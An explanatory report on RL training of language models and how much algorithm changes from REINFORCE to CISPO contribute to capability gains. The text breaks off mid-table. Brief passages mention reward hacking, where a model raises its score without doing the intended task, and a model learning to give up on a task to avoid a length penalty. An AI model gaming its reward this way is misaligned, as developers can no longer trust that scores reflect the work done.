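# How much do improvements in reinforcement learning algorithms contribute to language model capability gains?

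## What is trained when reinforcement learning is applied to a language model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is adjusted so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. RL adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its output depends on. The action is an answer the model generates. Researchers call the model the policy in this setting because it defines a probability distribution over answers.

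RL is usually the last stage of training. In pretraining, a developer trains the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same objective to a smaller set of example answers. Both stages fit the network to a fixed external dataset, whereas in RL the model learns from its own output. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) draws this contrast while examining how early RL can begin.

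Developers do not always keep to that order. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero, which the company made by running RL directly on a base model, and R1, for which it alternated SFT and RL twice. The stages have since become harder to separate. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December 2026, Lambert (2026) describes a "mid-training" stage in which developers train the model on worked reasoning before RL starts, and says it is unclear whether any base model with minimal reasoning ability still exists. Some of the skill a model shows after RL may therefore come from earlier training.

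### One training step

DeepSeek published the settings for R1-Zero, so its run can serve as the worked case. A step begins with a prompt, say a competition mathematics problem. The model generates 16 separate answers to it, drawing tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. Each one is a rollout: a complete attempt, reasoning included, of up to 32,768 tokens in the first part of the run. A program then compares each final answer with the known solution. (R1-Zero also earned reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, which can be left aside here.)

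Suppose four of the 16 rollouts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score, 0.25, is the baseline. Subtracting it from each rollout's score gives the advantage, which is +0.75 for each correct rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, then divides this difference by the spread of the scores, which the next section covers. The training software adjusts the weights to make the correct rollouts more probable and the wrong ones less so, in proportion to their advantages. If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

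The score covers the answer as a whole. With a group average as baseline, every token in a correct rollout is reinforced equally, including the tokens of a false start that the model later abandoned. Training can distinguish useful tokens from useless ones only over many rollouts. Each R1-Zero step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. During the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Later runs are much larger. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that the American company Reflection AI generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, to train its model Beam.

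### Where the reward comes from

For many requests, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. RL from human feedback (RLHF) handles these by training a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked four to nine model outputs for the same prompt. The team trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, and it is trained so that the difference between two answers' numbers gives the log odds that a person would prefer the first. RL then ran on 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using an algorithm called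 PPO, with the reward model supplying every score.

Such a reward is only an estimate of what people want. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose ratings were not in the training data about 70% of the time, while contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A policy trained heavily to maximize the reward can drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. To limit this, the team added a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the SFT model.

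RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checking program. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name in *Tülu 3*. One of their training sets was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The program compares the last number in the model's answer with the solution and gives 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise. The team kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, and trained with PPO. They got better results from the checker's score alone than from adding a reward model's score to it.

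DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale RL, where the model raises its score without doing the intended task. It still used reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, which a checker can't verify, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

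### The policy gradient

Underneath both kinds of training lies the same calculation, the policy gradient. For each sampled answer, find the change in the weights that would make that answer more probable, multiply it by how far the answer's reward exceeded the baseline, and average over many samples. As a formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

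Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected reward, x for a prompt, y for an answer sampled from the policy π, R for the reward and b for the baseline. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The logarithm makes it possible to estimate the gradient by averaging over sampled answers, since summing over every possible answer is infeasible. This works because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The reward enters only as a number, so the formula is the same whether a neural network, a person or a short script produced it.

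The baseline reduces noise. For example, a model might have two equally likely answers, worth 11 and 10 points, and a single weight that shifts probability towards the better one. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse. Without a baseline, sampling the better answer pushes the weight by +5.5 and sampling the worse one pushes it by −5. The average push of +0.25 is correct, but any single sample is nearly all noise. With a baseline of 10.5, each sample gives exactly +0.25.

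Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so a constant push on every answer, weighted by how often each occurs, cancels to zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, explains that this holds for any baseline that does not depend on the answer being scored. R1-Zero's group average does not quite meet this condition, since each rollout's own score is part of the average. With 16 rollouts, subtracting that average shrinks the expected gradient to 15/16 of its length without changing its direction. Noise is a bigger problem when rewards are sparse and each sample scores either 0 or 1, as is normally the case in RLVR.

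### What can differ between two models

When a laboratory releases a model that beats its predecessor, and both went through RL, at least six things may have improved:

- The base model. Lambert and colleagues named it as a confounding factor and repeated some of their RL from a weaker starting model. That model reached the same reward on the training problems, but starting from the stronger one usually gave better test scores.
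- The prompts and environments, meaning the questions or, for models that act as agents, the simulated computers on which they practise. *Tülu 3* used about 30,000 prompts for RLVR. Lambert puts current agent training at roughly a million environments.
- The quality of the reward. Reflection penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that under a naive version of the penalty a model just learns not to solve the task, because giving up is shorter.
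- RL compute. By Lambert's count, RL for DeepSeek's R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) as pretraining. For Beam the figure is more than 170%. The chips spend much of that time generating rollouts, so RL's share of the actual arithmetic is smaller.
- Numerical precision and systems. Developers often generate rollouts with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two can disagree about the probability of the same token. To avoid idle chips, some also load new weights while rollouts are still in progress, so that one rollout mixes older and newer policies. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that RL algorithms tolerate some of this staleness, but that samples which are too stale degrade learning.
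- The RL algorithm in the narrow sense: the rule that turns scored answers into a weight update. It consists of the loss, the method of estimating the advantage, any clipping (a limit on how much a single update can exploit a change in probability) and regularization such as the KL penalty.

A recipe consists of an algorithm and settings such as batch size, precision, data filtering and length limits. It can improve a great deal without any change to the algorithm. For example, DeepSeek used GRPO throughout R1-Zero's training, but accuracy and answer length both jumped when it doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

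The contributors also depend on one another. Antonoglou's remedy for the token penalty was a very large amount of RL, so in that case a better reward helped only with more compute. Laboratories tend to report such improvements together. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) treats model development as a single system-level optimization problem and credits its RL recipe and infrastructure jointly with sustaining long, steady gains. Lambert does rank the contributors, though from experience as a practitioner rather than from measurement. He calls RL at the frontier "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem" and adds that the learning signal comes mostly from data engineering.

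### Narrow and broad senses of "algorithm"

Much of the published work on "algorithmic progress" uses the word far more loosely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on one capability scale, counts a model as having higher algorithmic quality if it needed less training compute to reach the same capability. That definition treats everything except compute as part of the algorithm, including better data. One researcher, writing in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, prefers "software progress" and says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. The researcher's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and that data may account for most of the fall. The researcher also warns that existing estimates do not fully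 capture improvements in post-training, the part of the process that includes RL.

How much of R1-Zero's 62-point rise on the AIME counts as algorithmic progress depends on which sense is used. In the broad sense, nearly all of it does, because DeepSeek's RL used about a twentieth of the GPU-hours of pretraining, so added compute seems to explain little of the rise. In the narrow sense, the gain from a better RL algorithm is only the difference between GRPO's result and what an older algorithm such as PPO would have achieved with the same base model, questions, checker and compute. That difference could be several points or nothing. It can't be determined from the AIME curve, which follows a single algorithm throughout training and so measures only the value of doing RL at all in that setting.

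The same ambiguity affects the best-known argument that data matter more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) names the switch to RLVR as the first of the few truly algorithmic changes with massive impact, while noting that it depends vitally on datasets. But *Tülu 3* made that switch with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, and changed the source of the reward, not the update rule. The leading example of an algorithmic advance in this period therefore falls mostly outside the narrow sense of "algorithm", which this report uses from here on.

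Pretraining offers a partial precedent for how unevenly gains can be spread across innovations, leaving aside changes in data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most individual innovations improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. The change from LSTM networks to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. The study extrapolated to those levels from experiments about five orders of magnitude smaller, and it did not cover RL.

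The share of capability gains that comes from better update rules matters for forecasting. If that share is large, progress could continue with total compute held constant, a possibility that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* links to a rapid, software-only intelligence explosion. The share also affects how capability spreads, because any competent team can copy a published loss function, while a million training environments and ten thousand chips take money and time to assemble.

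## What did each algorithm from REINFORCE to CISPO change?

Policy-gradient algorithms for language models share one basic update and differ mainly in the coefficient that multiplies each token's gradient. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, defines an algorithm as the rule that turns the reward into this coefficient, and treats the training data and the reward function as separate components. This definition is close to the narrow sense of "algorithm".

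The coefficient has two main parts, the advantage and a correction for rollouts that an older version of the policy produced. Two examples show how the methods differ: a group of eight rollouts, two of them correct, and a single token whose probability is now 1.5 times what it was when the model sampled it.

### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the plainest working version of the policy gradient. Its loss for one rollout is

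$$L_{\text{REINFORCE}}=-\sum_t\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. The minus sign is there because training software minimizes losses.

In principle, a token should get credit only for rewards that come after it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) shows that leaving out the rewards that came before a token changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. This makes no difference for most language models, because their only reward arrives after the last token.

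The baseline can simply be the batch's average score, but an average over unrelated prompts is a poor guide to any one of them. If the batch average is 0.6 and a hard problem has two correct rollouts out of eight, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.4 and each incorrect one gets −0.6. The six negative advantages outweigh the two positive ones, so the update mostly reflects the difficulty of the problem. That effect averages out over many samples, but until then it adds noise.

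REINFORCE also uses each batch only once. The formula assumes the current weights generated the rollouts, which stops being true after the first update. Generating rollouts takes a lot of computing time, so developers want to make several updates from each batch.

### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) came out of an attempt to do that. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, noted that repeated updates on the same data often changed the policy so much that they destroyed its performance. Their remedy starts from the importance ratio, which compares a token's probability now with its probability under the policy that generated it:

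$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the current policy would produce a token 1.5 times as often as the old one did, each sample of it should count 1.5 times. Left alone, though, an optimizer can go on raising the ratio of every rewarded token. PPO limits the benefit of doing so:

$$L_{\text{PPO}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

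Here A_t is the advantage, |y| is the number of tokens, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. ε is usually 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

If the token whose ratio is 1.5 has an advantage of +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which stays constant under a small change in the weights, so the token's gradient is zero. If the advantage were −1, the terms would be −1.5 and −1.2 and the minimum would be −1.5, so the gradient would remain and push the token's probability back down. The clip therefore removes a token's gradient only when the policy has already moved far enough in the rewarded direction. When the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, the coefficient has no upper limit, so the training library verl adds a second clip at 3 by default.

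Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty on each step averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because performance on one task fell far below that of the untrained policy. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, trained from scratch, so these results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

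The clip works with any advantage. PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic, a second network that forecasts the final score from the tokens so far and learns by minimizing its squared error. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) turns the forecasts into a separate advantage for each token. Leaving the KL penalty aside, let δ_t be the change in the forecast when the model adds token t. For the last token, the actual score takes the place of the new forecast. Then

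$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

with λ between 0 and 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but training on language models almost always leaves this out.)

Suppose a correct rollout, with a final score of 1, has three tokens, and the critic forecasts 0.25 before the first, 0.25 before the second and 0.75 before the third. The changes from each forecast to the next, and from the last forecast to the final score, are 0, 0.5 and 0.25. With λ = 0, these changes are the advantages, and the second token gets most of the credit. With λ = 1, each advantage is the final score minus the forecast before the token, which gives 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. A low λ gives steadier estimates that inherit the critic's errors, while λ = 1 avoids that bias but restores the noise of the final score. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, which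 here produces 0.70, 0.74 and 0.25. At that setting, the gap between the final score and the critic's last forecast, 100 tokens later, enters a token's advantage with a weight of about 0.6%. In a rollout of thousands of tokens, the advantages of early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's accuracy.

The critic is often hard to train well. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it harder to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The critic is also typically about as large as the policy, and in RLHF it is a fourth large network alongside the policy, the reward model and a frozen reference model.

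The reference model serves the KL penalty. The standard RLHF version of PPO subtracts the following amount from the reward at each token:

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point over the whole run, whereas the clip only restrains movement within one batch. Lambert argues that the penalty makes the difference between PPO and REINFORCE matter far less for fine-tuning than for training an agent from scratch.

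The clip also has no effect on the first update from a batch, because the current and old policies are identical and every ratio is 1. PPO's gradient is then the same as that of REINFORCE with the same advantages, apart from the averaging over tokens. A developer who makes only one update per batch therefore never uses the clip, and Lambert reports that this is common. *Tülu 3*, for example, used four updates per batch for its two smaller models but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

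### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the critic, the reward model and the rollouts. It starts from the goal of RLHF, a high reward minus β times the KL distance from the reference model. That goal has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(R/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

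$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where π* is the best policy and Z the rescaling factor. Z would require a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Such differences are all that a reward model learns, so the policy can take its place in the loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)$$

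Here y^w is the preferred answer, y^l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts log odds into a probability. Training resembles supervised fine-tuning on pairs. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, weighted by β times the probability the policy assigns to the wrong ranking. That probability starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the policy learns to distinguish the two answers.

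DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so a policy that develops a new kind of mistake during training gets no feedback on it. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the preferred answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. *DeepSeekMath* reports a related test with a simpler method, fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sampled answers that were correct. Sampling from the current model and sampling from the initial one gave similar results early in training, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later. Shen and colleagues place DPO outside the policy-gradient family because it replaces the expected reward with a different objective.

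### RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO

Another way to simplify PPO is to keep the rollouts and drop only the critic. If the model answers the same prompt several times, its other attempts show how hard the prompt is. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other rollouts as the baseline. With K rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

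and the loss is that of REINFORCE. In the group of eight, a correct rollout has seven companions, one of them correct. Its baseline is 1/7 and its advantage is 6/7, or +0.857. A wrong rollout has two correct companions, so its advantage is −2/7, or −0.286.

Subtracting the plain group average of 0.25 gives +0.75 and −0.25 instead. Multiplying those by 8/7 gives +0.857 and −0.286, the same values as RLOO. The same holds for any scores and any group size K, with the factor K/(K−1). A plain group average, as used in R1-Zero's training, shrinks the gradient, and the extra factor cancels that shrinkage. If every group has eight rollouts and nothing else in the loss changes, the two methods differ only in step size. Adjusting the learning rate can remove that difference, and Adam, the usual optimizer, already removes most of it because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

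Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's ratio and clip but gets its advantages from the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\text{SD}(R)}$$

$$L_{\text{GRPO}}=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

R̄ is the average score in the group, SD(R) is the standard deviation of those scores, and G is the number of rollouts. D is an estimate of the KL distance at each token, equal to π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. DeepSeek moved this penalty from the reward to the loss so that it would not complicate the comparison within the group. In the example, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with a divisor of seven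 instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

For this one group, GRPO's advantages are also just a multiple of the mean-centred ones. But the multiple depends on how many rollouts are correct:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean-centred (correct / wrong) | RLOO | GRPO | GRPO as a multiple of mean-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +1.000 / −0.143 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 | +0.750 / −0.250 | +0.857 / −0.286 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 2.31 |
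| 4 | +0.500 / −0.500 | +0.571 / −0.571 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 2.00 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right, an effect that no learning rate can reproduce.

GRPO saves memory. When a program checks the answers and the developer drops the KL penalty, as many do for reasoning tasks, the policy is the only large network left. However, GRPO needs many rollouts per prompt (DeepSeek originally used 64) and doesn't assign separate credit to each token, as a critic does. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that recovers some of this detail by having a reward model score every reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. In the original experiments, DeepSeek made only one update per batch, so the clip that GRPO inherited from PPO had no effect.

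Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", in 2025 to remove two biases. It stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which leaves mean-centred advantages that match RLOO's up to a constant. Lambert notes that this has a drawback, because a problem with a single correct rollout loses its extra weight even though the model may have the most to learn from such hard problems.

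The other bias comes from the factor 1/|y_i|. GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets. For correct answers, the short ones get the larger push per token. The combination can favour long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, the maximum length L_max:

$$L_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=-\frac{1}{G\,L_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

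According to Lambert, the factor 1/|y_i| came from common practice in writing PPO code and is not part of the formal derivation. Removing it, as Dr. GRPO does, is therefore closer to correcting an error than to introducing a new idea about learning.

### DAPO

DAPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, is a collection of changes to GRPO. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DAPO}}=-\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

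DAPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to between 0.8 and 1.28. An upper limit on this ratio leaves improbable tokens the least room to rise in absolute terms. With a limit of 1.2, a token that starts at 1% loses its gradient once it passes 1.2%, while one that starts at 80% can reach 96%. Raising the limit to 1.28 lets the rarer token reach 1.28%, which is meant to keep the model exploring. Clipping matters in DAPO because the method makes 16 updates from each batch, which gives the ratios time to move away from 1.

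DAPO also changes the averaging, so that every token in the batch counts equally. Suppose a group contained two rollouts, of 1,000 and 9,000 tokens. GRPO would give each rollout half the weight, so a token in the short one would count nine times as much as a token in the long one. DAPO would give the long rollout 90% of the weight. Dr. GRPO would split the weight as DAPO does, but its divisor does not vary with the lengths of the rollouts in the batch.

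DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces groups in which all the scores are equal, since the model learns nothing from them. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a similar method, which collects rollouts with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer holds a full batch. Both methods require generating more rollouts. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of eight will be wrong 43% of the time, so filling the batch with such problems takes about 1.8 times as many rollouts. Dynamic sampling changes the data used for updates but not the update rule, so it belongs to the recipe, as does DAPO's penalty for overlong answers. Gains from DAPO as a whole therefore don't come purely from a better algorithm.

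### GSPO

The next two methods both address problems with token-level ratios in large models. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trouble Alibaba's Qwen team had with GRPO on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks, called experts, for each token. In a 48-layer model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated by the same rollout. This made token probabilities, and therefore the ratios, jump for reasons unrelated to the reward. The team had earlier worked around this by recording which experts were active and forcing the model to reuse them, which took extra memory and communication.

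Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\rho_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}\qquad L_{\text{GSPO}}=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

The advantages are the same as in GRPO. Jumps in individual tokens' probability ratios largely average out, so the clipping range has to be much narrower. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in their tuned GRPO baseline.

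If the token with a ratio of 1.5 is in a correct rollout of 2,000 tokens and no other token has changed, the rollout's ratio is 1.0002. That is inside the range, so all 2,000 tokens keep their gradient. If the rollout had only 1,000 tokens, its ratio would be 1.00041, just outside the range, and every token would lose its gradient. GSPO thus discards whole rollouts. In the Qwen experiments, it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet training still improved the model more for the same compute.

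Zheng and colleagues justify the change with the theory of importance sampling. They argue that a weight corrects for a changed distribution only on average over many samples, and that GRPO has just one sample from each next-token distribution. They also want the correction to apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole answer. That reasoning supports using the exact ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, but GSPO takes the nth root of that ratio, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens that has become twice as likely gets a weight of 1.0007 instead of 2. Weights so close to 1 seem unlikely to correct much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a direct test on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Removing the sequence-level weights but keeping the sequence-level clip left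 the learning curves mostly overlapping. In that test, at least, GSPO's effect came mainly from which rollouts the clip left out.

### CISPO

*Clipped IS-weight policy optimization* (CISPO; "IS" stands for importance sampling) comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) traces poor results with GRPO to the tokens that clipping removed. These included words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The base model gave them low probabilities, so the first update on a batch tended to push their ratios past the limit. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, and these tokens were clipped from the later ones. DAPO's higher limit helped less than MiniMax had hoped.

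CISPO goes back to the form of REINFORCE and caps the weight:

$$L_{\text{CISPO}}=-\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

The marker "sg" (stop-gradient) means that the software treats the capped ratio as a constant, so the gradient comes only from the log-probability, which the cap doesn't affect.

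Return to the token with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1, and set CISPO's cap at 1.2 to match PPO. The token's coefficient is then 1.2. Full importance sampling would give 1.5, and PPO gives 0. The number 1.2 appears in both PPO and CISPO, but in PPO it is the height of a flat stretch of the objective, where there is no slope to follow, while in CISPO it multiplies a gradient that still exists. (Lambert lists 2.0 as the cap in a comparison of such methods. At that value the token would keep its full weight of 1.5.)

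The cap biases the gradient slightly. PPO's clip was meant to stop the policy from pushing a token further once it had passed the limit, and with the cap, nothing in the loss does this. *MiniMax-M1* describes an optional mask that restores PPO's rule for dropping tokens. The rest of CISPO comes from GRPO (group advantages) and DAPO (token-level averaging, dynamic sampling and a length penalty). Capping importance weights is an older statistical technique called truncated importance sampling, which Lambert traces to a 2008 paper. MiniMax kept CISPO for its next generation of models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

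The reasons behind GSPO and CISPO seem to conflict. MiniMax developed CISPO because it thought losing clipped tokens hurt training, yet GSPO clips far more tokens and still works. Both can be right if the harm depends on which tokens are clipped. PPO's clip mainly removes improbable tokens that training has begun to favour, whereas GSPO clips whole responses and so removes common and rare tokens together. Neither MiniMax nor Alibaba, which developed GSPO, tested this explanation.

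### Score centering

The ratio in PPO corrects for updates made since the rollout. The other mismatch is the disagreement over token probabilities between the rollout software (the sampler) and the update software (the trainer). Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that this adds an unwanted term to the update. "Score" here has its statistical meaning, the gradient of a token's log-probability, and not the mark an answer receives. If q is the sampler's distribution, s a token's score and s̄ the average score under the sampler, the expected update after a given stretch of text is

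$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s+\text{Cov}_q(R,s)$$

The covariance is the learning signal, because it links particular tokens to higher or lower rewards. The other term is drift, which is zero when the sampler and trainer agree, because s̄ is then zero.

Suppose the trainer gives two tokens equal probability, but rounding makes the sampler choose the first one 60% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so training should favor neither. With scores of +0.5 and −0.5, the average update is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1 towards the first token. The trainer makes that token more likely and passes its new weights to the sampler, which adds its own bias, and the cycle repeats. Score centering subtracts the average score of 0.1 from each token's score. The updates become +0.4 and −0.6, which average to zero under the sampler's probabilities.

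Drift remains even after subtracting the group average from the rewards. The advantages sum to zero over complete rollouts, but the expected advantage is positive partway through a promising answer. Marek and Ryabinin observe that an exact critic would cancel this drift by supplying the right baseline at every token. Dropping the critic therefore had a drawback that appears only when the sampler's and trainer's policies differ.

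Their loss adds one term to the policy gradient:

$$L_{\text{SC}}=-A\Big(\log p_{y_t}-\sum_v\text{sg}(q_v)\,\log p_v\Big)$$

Here p is the trainer's distribution and v runs over the vocabulary. Storing q in full would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin instead store the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the trainer, which kept running time within 1% of that of other methods. The signal still reflects the sampler's distribution, so they recommend adding importance weights for very stale rollouts. *s³* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating models, uses such a combination. It masks tokens with extreme ratios, then applies score centering to remove the drift that remains after masking.

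### The changes side by side

| Method | Baseline for the advantage | Importance ratio | Clipping | Normalization and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Any value independent of the answer, such as a batch average | None | None | One update per batch |
| PPO | Critic's forecast at each token | Per token | No gradient beyond 0.8 or 1.2 in the favoured direction | Averages over each rollout's tokens; KL penalty in the reward |
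| DPO | None; compares two answers | Trained policy against reference model | None | Fixed preference pairs, no rollouts |
| RLOO | Mean of the other rollouts | None | None | Several rollouts per prompt |
| GRPO | Group mean | Per token | As PPO | Divides by the group's standard deviation; each rollout counts equally; KL penalty in the loss |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | Per token | As PPO | No standard deviation; divides by a fixed length |
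| DAPO | Group mean | Per token | Range widened to 0.8–1.28 | Each token counts equally; replaces groups with uniform scores |
| GSPO | Group mean | Per rollout, as a geometric mean | Whole rollouts, at about 0.9997 and 1.0004 | Divides by the group's standard deviation |
| CISPO | Group mean | Per token | Caps the weight and keeps the gradient | Each token counts equally; dynamic sampling as in DAPO |
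| Score centering | Any | Optional | None of its own | Subtracts the sampler's average score at each token |

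## How can an algorithm's share of a gain be measured?

To isolate an RL algorithm's contribution, researchers need a second model that differs only in using the old algorithm. Developers seldom train this second model at full size, because a long run costs too much to repeat with a method they have already abandoned. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller experiments, and their design affects how much of the gain is attributed to the algorithm.

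### Adding one change or removing one

Suppose a laboratory improves both its algorithm and its training data, and its model's test score rises from 40 to 55. Training all four combinations gives these (invented) scores:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 40 | 50 |
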